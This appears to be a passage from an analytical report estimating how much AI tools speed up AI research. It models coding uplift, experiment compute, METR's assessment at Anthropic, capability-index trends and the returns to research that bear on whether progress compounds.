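Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and ρ is a convenient way of rewriting it. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. At σ = 0, more of one input is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes in Kwa's comparison. At high values of σ, one input can easily replace the other, as with butter and margarine.

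The choice of σ seems to matter a lot. If the amount of code grows eightfold, other work stays the same and β is 0.5, research output rises 1.3-fold when σ is 0.25, 1.8-fold when it is 0.5, 2.8-fold when it is 1 and 3.7-fold when it is 2.

### Eight times the code

Kwa's July 2026 estimate begins with Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as before. It assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI does nothing for the other half of their work. With Cobb-Douglas, researchers do best to keep dividing their time as before, so N stays at 1:

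labour uplift = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

With other values of the elasticity σ, researchers would shift their time between tasks, which nearly cancels the effect of σ on the answer. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people who code faster soon have all the code they can use and spend the freed hours elsewhere, so they must be coding extremely fast if their code output has still risen eightfold. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a modest gain in speed is enough to produce the same rise.

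To put numbers on this, let g be how many times faster researchers write code per hour and U the labour uplift. If people divide their time in the best way,

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and code output = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1).

Setting code output to 8 and β to 0.5 gives one value of g and one of U for each σ:

| Elasticity (σ) | Coding speed per hour (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift (U) |
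|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The close agreement is partly luck. For values of σ near 1, σ has no effect on U when code output is e² ≈ 7.4 times its old level, and 8 is close to that. With 16 times the code output, an elasticity of 0.5 would give an uplift of 3.2, compared with 4 under Cobb-Douglas.

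The share of time spent coding affects the uplift much more than σ does. Kwa set the share at one half because that was roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked. Under Cobb-Douglas, a share of 30% would give an uplift of 1.9, and 70% would give 4.3. Assuming that AI helps only with code lowers the estimate. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be 3.2.

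Kwa rules out elasticities below 0.5 because researchers would then have to be coding more than 23 times as fast as before, while spending less than 17% of their time on it. But Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort in ordinary software work. If code and other research work were equally hard to substitute for each other, the eightfold rise in code would require people to code about 270 times as fast. It would be more natural to conclude that much of the new code is worth less than the old code.

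### Is the new code worth as much?

AI probably speeds up some code far more than other code, so Kwa also tries a version in which routine, low-stakes code gets most of the benefit. If routine code used to take up half of all coding time, an eightfold rise would mean writing it 23 times as fast, but high-stakes code only 2.8 times as fast. The labour uplift then falls to about 2.5. Other plausible shares of coding time give an uplift between 2.3 and 2.7.

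AI also tends to write longer code for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers who finished tasks both with and without AI added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use it (margin of error 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing the eightfold increase in output by 1.8 leaves a 4.4-fold increase and lowers the uplift to about 2. Longer code probably does not explain most of the rise, because Anthropic's output per person has more than tripled since late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code and output was 2.5 times the old level.

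Some new code does its job but is barely useful. At METR, people have used AI to build a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. CES accounts for some of this, since each extra line adds less value than the last, but only if researchers divide their time sensibly. They may write too much code with AI because it can be fun. The programmers in METR's first trial kept using AI while it slowed them down.

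Kwa settles on an uplift of around 2.5 and thinks a figure below 2 is unlikely. Nate Rush, a METR colleague who commented on a draft, finds a twofold uplift plausible but objects to drawing so much from a single measure. If AI code is one and a half times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Rush reckons, Anthropic is producing only about 2.5 times as much real code. With half of research time spent coding, that gives an uplift of

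2.5^0.5 ≈ 1.6.

Rush's figures fit the other evidence better. The engineers and researchers in METR's survey estimated that AI raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that Mythos Preview gave Anthropic's staff an uplift of about 1.55. Agents have improved since then, so Kwa's 2.5 could be right by now, but 2.8 is better treated as an upper estimate for coding help alone.

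### Adding experiment compute

Faster researchers still need chips to test their ideas. Greenblatt suggests a Cobb-Douglas rule for combining the two:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and labour here rises in step with labour uplift. The exponents add up to one, so a lab whose staff and experiment compute both became three times as fast would make software progress three times as fast. If only the staff speed up, Kwa's 2.8-fold uplift gives

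2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.8.

Rush's lower figure gives about 1.3. Doubling software progress without extra compute takes an uplift of about 3.5.

The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt also finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, with either labour or compute having the larger one. If labour has the larger exponent, a 2.8-fold uplift makes software progress 2.1 times as fast, and doubling the speed takes a 2.7-fold uplift. If compute has the larger exponent, the same 2.8-fold uplift makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the speed takes a tenfold uplift.

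Doubling overall progress is harder still, because part of that progress comes from larger training runs. Greenblatt's constants imply that it would take an uplift of about 5.3, and he thinks a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies around 8. Anthropic has said it would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes. If the company meant the fourfold gain in its staff survey, the required uplift would be 40, which Greenblatt finds hard to believe.

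The rule also implies that a lab can speed up software progress just by buying chips. According to Kwa, compute is tripling every year. If experiment compute triples too, software progress speeds up by a factor of 3^0.45 ≈ 1.6, almost as much as from a 2.8-fold labour uplift. Tadepalli says a lab whose researchers get faster also has a strong incentive to expand its experiment compute. A defector trying to keep its program secret may not be able to expand its compute, since large chip purchases are hard to hide.

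### Can more research labour make up for fewer chips?

Greenblatt's rule assumes an elasticity of 1 between labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A lab that wants its research done cheaply will shift towards whichever input has become relatively cheaper, and the size of the shift shows how easily one replaces the other. In symbols,

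ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r),

where K is research compute, H the number of staff, w the average wage and r the price of compute. Each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute should raise compute per person by σ percent.

With 27 yearly observations, they estimated σ at 2.58, meaning that labour and compute replace each other easily. Then they changed what counts as an input. Research on larger models may need larger experiments, so they replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run:

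E = x × research compute ÷ training compute

The factor x accounts for learning from small experiments. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size is good enough, x is 1,000. With this factor included, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

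The two answers differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs used far more of it per person, as we would expect if compute could replace staff. But frontier models grew so quickly that experiments at their scale became more expensive relative to wages. Labs still devoted a larger share of their spending to these experiments, which suggests that they had no good substitute for them.

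Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The raw-compute version uses better data. But if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed enormously. The raw-compute estimate is also less stable. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices, while the frontier-experiment estimates stay near zero or below.

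Both versions have a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of frontier experiments never changed, which could make the version based on frontier experiments badly wrong.

The elasticity can lower the estimate much more than it can raise it. If I put Kwa's 2.8-fold uplift into a CES function with Greenblatt's weights, software progress speeds up by a factor of 1.8 under Cobb-Douglas (an elasticity of 1), 1.9 with an elasticity of 2.58, and about 1.6 with an elasticity of 0.5. With an elasticity of zero, it does not speed up at all.

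The truth probably lies between these extremes. The optimiser Muon began in a contest for tiny models and was later used to train large ones, so researchers can learn a good deal from small experiments. But some ideas yield large gains only at scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times as large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of such ideas may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency, and that better data may account for most software progress.

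Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much computing power went into developing 36 innovations used in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the computing power required doubled every year. Leading labs' total computing power has grown faster than that so far. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. A state whose chip supply stopped growing could run fewer of these compute-heavy experiments each year, however good its coding assistants were.

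### How much compute goes to experiments

The most detailed figures are for OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Press reports put it at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users, and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumes two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the total for research and development, including training, $5 billion, nearly three quarters of the company's compute spending.

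Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training run for each released model. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The estimates for all the final runs add up to about half a billion dollars, the 9.6% that Denain and Wu report. The experiments cost at most the other $4.5 billion.

These figures cast further doubt on the ratio that Whitfill and Wu used. Outsiders do not know how OpenAI divides "research" from "training", and much of what it calls training may be experiments. Research could then use several times as much compute as final training runs, instead of a third as much. If the ratio was off by the same factor every year, neither estimate of σ would change, but nobody knows whether the true ratio stayed the same for a decade.

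Research's share of compute has changed since 2024, at least at OpenAI, where serving users took about half of all compute in 2025. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent most of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 on research and development, and less than a third on serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes letting the public see how labs allocate their compute, which would make estimates like these much easier to check.

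Spending also offers a rough test of Greenblatt's exponents. Under Cobb-Douglas, a lab that spends well divides its budget in proportion to the exponents. If experiments cost OpenAI $4.5 billion, Greenblatt's exponents imply that its research staff should have cost about $5.5 billion. But compute probably made up most of the company's costs, which suggests a larger exponent for compute. The test somewhat understates the value of labour, because a budget reflects the value of hiring more people, and making the existing staff faster is worth more.

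### What better tools add to software progress

Greenblatt's rule can also be used to estimate how much a leader's advantage in each tool would speed up its software progress. The table assumes that both states have the same number of researchers and chips, and that researchers spend half their time coding.

| Leader's advantage | Gain on the task | Effect on software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tools a generation ahead | 1.24 to 2 times as much code | 1.06 to 1.21 times |
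| An AI model that chooses experiments | 1.1 to 2.3 times as much from each unit of experiment compute | 1.04 to 1.45 times |
| Better kernels | About 3% more compute | 1.01 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make the leader's software progress between 1.1 and 1.8 times as fast as the defector's. The top of the range is unlikely because it requires the leader to have autonomous coding agents while the defector has only autocomplete, and assumes that a model's skill at choosing experiments on one chip carries over to a whole lab. Most of the possible gain comes from choosing experiments, and none of the strictly narrow tools chooses them better than the free tuners do.

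A strict tool-only agreement would leave the leader with something closer to Google's 2024 assistant, which made engineers about 1.27 times as fast on a coding task. With half of research time spent coding, that multiplies research labour by 1.13 and speeds up software progress by about 7%. With better kernels as well, the leader's software progress would be roughly 8% faster than that of a defector with no coding assistant.

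## Checking the estimate against the measured pace of progress

If the estimates of labour uplift are right, companies that use AI heavily should already be improving their models faster than they used to. Rush's uplift of 1.6 and Kwa's of 2.8, before adjustments, imply that software progress is 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI. If software accounts for two thirds of overall progress, as Greenblatt guesses, overall progress would be 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast. A model that chose experiments as well as Opus 5.5 did in *TasteVal* could raise the higher figure to about 2.

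A change of that size should show up in models' test scores, but no single test can show it for long. Scores on an easy test stop rising once models get nearly everything right, and scores on a very hard one stay near zero until models reach a certain level.

### One scale from many tests

Epoch AI's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who took different tests. In a common form,

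expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known results.

Suppose a is 0.1, and two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 170. A model with a capability of 150 should score 73% on the easier one and 12% on the harder one. A model at 190 should score 99% and 88%. Further progress would barely change the score on the easier benchmark, but would still show on the harder one. Enough models have been tested on both easier and harder benchmarks to link them, so an old model and a new one can be placed on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

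Epoch AI arbitrarily set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. On this scale, the best model's score rose from 122 in March 2023 to 174 in November 2026, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends.

Anthropic has its own version of the index, which combines about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks with Epoch AI's public data. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, few results link the two sets, so scores on Anthropic's version are not directly comparable with public ones. To check whether progress has changed pace, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. A ratio of 2 means that models gained twice as many points a year after the date as before it.

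That ratio assumes that points are worth the same anywhere on the scale, and nobody can show that ten points near the top represent the same improvement as ten near the bottom. The ratio also depends on which benchmarks the index includes. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models do better on programming tests, and worse on mathematics, than their general scores would suggest. A company that improved mainly at programming would seem to speed up more on an index made up mostly of programming tests.

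### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside measurement comes from a METR team that worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, including scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

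METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's index, its models had gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since:

29 ÷ 15 ≈ 1.9.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the same data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

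The estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, and METR leaves two explanations open. If Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025 and has since caught up, 1.4 is closer to the truth. But if other companies tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, 1.4 is too low.

It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its guess, with a lot of uncertainty, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the causes multiply, AI alone makes progress

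2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

times as fast. The AI Futures Project uses the same figure, Globaia reports. It is higher than the 1.2 to 1.5 that coding help alone should give. Most of the gain comes from AI helping people, since AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers from this that the private case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

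### A faster pace or a one-time jump?

Some of the rise on the index may come from one unusually good model. Anthropic calculates that Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the earlier trend, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Opus 4.7, a later model from a smaller family of models, scored only about one point above that trend, which is within the margin of error.

A jump like this can look like a faster pace. If models steadily gain 15 points a year and one especially large model adds another six, the total for that year is 21 points, which looks like a 1.4-fold acceleration even though research is no faster.

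It is hard to explain everything this way, because Anthropic's unreleased models kept improving after Mythos Preview. But dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well. So the public data fit a moderate acceleration as well as they fit a near-doubling.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests another cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Anthropic's models did not speed up similarly until late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning later. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so they may not explain Anthropic's either.

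Epoch AI's figures support the first half of this account. The best score on its public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and linked it to reasoning models.

This explanation is compatible with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. The 80% figure is for October 2026, a year later, and AI could have become the main cause by then. But OpenAI's faster pace continued in a roughly straight line after its own break, so a better training method can apparently keep progress fast for some time. METR's reasons for attributing most of the faster progress to AI are in the redacted material.

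### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She accepts the doubling as roughly accurate and infers from it how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be.

Suppose software used to supply a share f of overall progress, and larger training runs supplied the rest. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, software progress has to become x times as fast to double the total:

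f × x + (1 − f) = 2, so x = 1 + 1/f.

x is 2.5 if f is two thirds and 3 if f is one half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The next step is to assume that labour and experiment compute matter equally. Software progress then grows with the square root of labour, so the labour uplift has to be the square of the software speed-up, between 4 and 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after a year the uplift has to be higher still to keep the new pace. Cotra arrives at a very uncertain estimate of about 10 and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

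The staff reports are weak evidence, because programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A tenfold uplift also implies that AI speeds up almost everything researchers do. If AI did 90% of their old work instantly and they did the other 10% at normal speed, they would finish all of it exactly ten times as fast. Anthropic seems unlikely to have reached that point while people still do so much of the most important work on training.

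### How much is due to extra chips?

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute kept growing at its old rate. But faster researchers give a lab a reason to buy more chips, and Tadepalli argues that this lowers the share of the acceleration due to AI.

Tadepalli starts from Greenblatt's rule, which makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. If extra chips cost no more than before, the lab gets the best value by buying K times as much experiment compute too, and software progress speeds up by a factor of

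K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

Labour contributes 55% of this gain (measured in logarithms) and compute contributes 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%:

AI: 0.55 × 80% = 44%

Compute: 0.45 × 80% = 36%

The other 20% stays unexplained. With a share of 44%, AI alone makes overall progress 2^0.44 ≈ 1.4 times as fast.

The labour uplift depends heavily on how compute is treated. The table uses Greenblatt's exponents and the assumption that software supplied two thirds of earlier progress. It leaves out Cotra's allowance for ideas getting harder to find, which would raise the uplifts.

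| Speed-up in overall progress | Speed-up in software progress | Labour uplift needed if experiment compute stays on its old trend | Labour uplift needed if experiment compute grows in step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 1.7 times | 2.1 times | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 2 times | 2.5 times | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| 3 times | 4 times | 12 | 4 |

If Anthropic's experiment compute has grown in step, doubling overall progress requires a labour uplift of only 2.5. Kwa's final estimate from the code data is also 2.5, adjusted from an initial 2.8.

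METR's interviews give Tadepalli some support. One researcher said people can now "spam 10 ideas" to see what works, and another said that ideas and compute were the only remaining bottlenecks. Tadepalli also notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, which leaves experiment compute as a possible cause. METR expected no serious shortage of experiment compute in the coming year, but that could be because Anthropic can keep buying more.

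The weakest assumption is that chips cost the same however many the lab uses. Anthropic has to buy them or take them from training runs and paying customers, so each expansion may cost more than the last. On Tadepalli's figures, AI's share would reach 80% if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling, or if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds such slow adjustment hard to believe, because dividing up compute is one of a lab's most important decisions.

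*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's total compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But the argument depends on experiment compute having grown faster after October 2025 than before, and total spending can't show whether it did.

Part of the disagreement may be about whether to attribute the effect of the extra chips to AI. Tadepalli suggests that METR could have done so because the chips only became worth having once AI could use them. The distinction still matters in a race. With a labour uplift of 2.5, a state that can expand its experiment compute in step doubles its overall pace of progress, while a state stuck on its old compute trend speeds up only 1.4 times. A defector that has to hide its chip purchases would probably be stuck on the old trend.

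The task-based estimate passes this check reasonably well. Tadepalli's split puts AI's effect at Anthropic at about 1.4, within the range of 1.2 to 1.5 expected from coding help. METR's 80% figure puts it at about 1.7, which would require AI to help with more than coding, perhaps by choosing experiments. The true effect is probably a little larger in either case, because researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period. If the task-based estimate is wrong, it is probably too low, at least for general agents, though a strictly narrow tool would still add much less.

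### Public records show no clear acceleration

METR also looked for signs of acceleration outside the labs. For its August 2026 note *How much has discovery accelerated?*, it had agents collect records of past discoveries in software security, mathematics and optimisation, then checked whether progress sped up around January 2026.

Reports of security flaws had risen sharply. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed nine flaws in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. Progress in mathematics had probably sped up too, but none of the seven optimisation records showed a clear change.

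Two of the seven are contests to train a small model quickly, one for text (the NanoGPT speedrun) and one for images. AI set the latest recognised record in the image contest, cutting the time by 23%, but that gain was not unusually large by historical standards. Stockfish, a chess program, has improved by about 50 rating points a year since 2013. By August, a language model had received credit for only one change to Stockfish, which made the program 0.6% faster. Gurobi, a company whose software solves planning and scheduling problems, reported a speed-up of 0.6% for its 2025 release, compared with 13.1% the year before.

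The record for matrix multiplication has improved sharply since then. The record is an exponent that describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the matrices. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered it by only 0.0024, to about 2.371. In October, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowered it to 2.25. This does little for AI training directly, because such methods are usually faster only for matrices far larger than those in a neural network, but it shows how quickly a record can change after years of little progress.

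METR offers several possible reasons for the difference between fields. People have spent a lot of money using AI to find security flaws, and AI may be better at that work. Good historical data are also easier to find in some fields than in others. Secrecy matters most for AI research, since a company that finds a better way to train models has reason to keep it to itself. Anthropic also limits how much the public version of Fable 5 helps with frontier AI development, so contestants may have had weaker help than the company's own staff.

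The flat records are therefore only weak evidence against an acceleration inside Anthropic. They are better evidence about people who have strong public models but no large lab behind them. By August 2026, the models had not visibly helped such people optimise well-studied programs faster, so a defector with good tools but few experienced researchers and few chips might not gain much from the tools either.

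### Anthropic's estimates and its threshold

Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI speeds up its progress rose quickly during 2026. When it introduced Mythos Preview in the spring, the company put the speedup well below 2 times. Mowshowitz reports that it estimated at least 1.5 times when it released Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7 times in the document published with Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate of 1.9 times is higher mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

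These numbers matter to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Cotra explains that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. If Tadepalli is right, the second condition is harder to judge than it looks, because AI makes the extra compute worth buying.

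METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed its early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already met that threshold.

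On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing to US securities regulators that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so the announcement is not a second measurement of the doubling.

### What outsiders should track

The easiest evidence to get is each new model's index score, preferably plotted separately for each company. If Anthropic's later models keep gaining close to 29 points a year without another increase in size, a one-time jump becomes a poor explanation. OpenAI's scores can test nostalgebraist's idea. OpenAI had its reasoning boost in 2024 and uses agents heavily, so a second clear break in its trend would be good evidence that agents speed up research. If its trend stays straight, Anthropic was probably catching up.

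Benchmarks may soon stop being useful for this check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, and models are also nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

Trials on a fixed task may stay usable for longer. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after roughly 4.4 hours, making it about 1.8 times as fast. Nobody had to work without AI, the requirement that drove developers away from METR's second trial. The design also compares better tools with worse ones, which is the relevant comparison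 for a race between a leader and a defector. But this was one task with a clear score, so the gain on a whole research project could be much smaller.

Anthropic now measures how much of its research AI does. It divides the work into 378 kinds of task and rates Claude's contribution to each every month, on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% in August. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general request, with a person approving the result. No part of the work was fully automatic. Claude helps produce the ratings, but they matched staff ratings exactly 59% of the time, compared with 35% for two staff members rating the same task. A rising share shows that AI is doing more of the work, but it doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. Anthropic would like other labs to publish the same measures.

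Revenue is easier to find than any of these but harder to interpret. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic, whose revenue grows about tenfold a year and makes up more of the total each year. Todd suggests watching whether Anthropic can keep growing that fast once it accounts for most of the revenue.

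The most useful missing figure is monthly experiment compute since 2024. Outsiders depend on what companies choose to release, which Toner and colleagues describe as patchy. If Anthropic's experiment compute grew no faster after October 2025 than before, Tadepalli's explanation is wrong, and METR's central estimate would imply a labour uplift of nearly 4 or more. If it grew two or three times as fast as researchers' output, added chips would account for most of the faster progress, and a lead in tools would be worth less to a state that could not also add chips.

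## Judging whether the gains compound

If Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast as before, the pace could settle at that level, making the doubling a one-off gain. The acceleration is self-sustaining if the pace instead keeps rising because each improvement brings the next one sooner, even if the lab adds no people or chips.

A lead grows faster if the acceleration is self-sustaining than if the gain is one-off. Suppose the defector doubles the efficiency of its software every six months, with each doubling halving the training compute needed for the same result. The leader's first doubling takes three months. Its later doublings also take three months each if the gain is one-off, but if the acceleration is self-sustaining, each takes 11% less time than the one before. The table shows how many doublings each state has completed.

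| Months | Defector | Leader with a one-off gain | Leader with self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 2 | 4 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 3 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 24 | 4 | 8 | 17.9 |

For most of the first year, an observer could hardly tell the two kinds of leader apart. After two years, the accelerating leader is ahead by about 14 doublings and the other by four. If the same calculation is carried further, the accelerating leader makes infinite progress after 27 and a half months. That can't happen, so something has to stop the acceleration, and the size of the lead depends heavily on how soon it does.

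If both states accelerate in the same way, a three-month lead stays three months long but covers more and more progress. It covers half a doubling when each doubling takes six months, and a full doubling when each takes three.

### The Jones model

The usual starting point is a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let A be the efficiency of a lab's software and R its research effort. Then

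speed of improvement = constant × R^λ × A^(1−β).

The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = constant × R^λ ÷ A^β.

With a fixed research staff, the growth rate falls as the software improves, because the easy ideas have already been found. A lab can keep the rate steady only by adding researchers. This has been normal in industries from farming to semiconductors.

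AI changes the model by adding to R. Suppose AI does all of the research on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress speeds up if the added researchers more than make up for new ideas getting harder to find.

For example, suppose a lab has 100 AI researchers who never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1). If β is 0.83, then after one doubling of efficiency the lab needs 178 researchers to keep its old growth rate. It now has 200, so the next doubling takes 11% less time. If β is 1.25, it needs 238 but has only 200, so the next doubling takes 19% longer.

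Researchers summarise this balance in a single number, the returns to research, r = λ/β. It is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The two cases above are r = 1.2 and r = 0.8. (If we count per doubling of research effort instead of software efficiency, the time each doubling takes falls by 13% at r = 1.2 and rises by 15% at r = 0.8.) Progress accelerates if r is above 1, keeps a constant pace if r is exactly 1, and gradually slows if r is below 1.

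In a short race, the starting pace can matter far more than this threshold. If the first doubling takes six months, software becomes about 31 times as efficient in two years at r = 1.2, 16 times at r = 1 and 9.5 times at r = 0.8. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives an example with r = 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but the software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. A leader whose progress is slowing could easily win a 16-month race if it started fast enough.

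### Estimates of r

Nobody has seen AI do all of AI research, so estimates of r come from data on human researchers. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, counted published papers to measure research effort and compared their growth with the growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates for three fields of AI run from about 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate is 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09).

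Estimates vary more widely across other kinds of software. Forethought cites central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for planning and scheduling), 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. In the simple model above, r = 1.2 produces this speedup only if software efficiency is already doubling about every two months when full automation arrives. Forethought estimated that it was doubling about every six months in early 2025.

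Ho and Whitfill don't put much trust in their own figures. Papers on language models leave out work that language models borrowed from other fields, such as a way of connecting layers that came from computer vision. To avoid counting papers, they also tried OpenAI's staff and compute as the measure of effort. Expressed as continuous yearly growth rates, compute grew by 1.3, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by about 1.1. They gave compute a weight of two thirds, based on its share of research spending, so

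r ≈ 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This estimate of r is just below the threshold instead of well above it. It leaves out the academic research that OpenAI also uses. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r.

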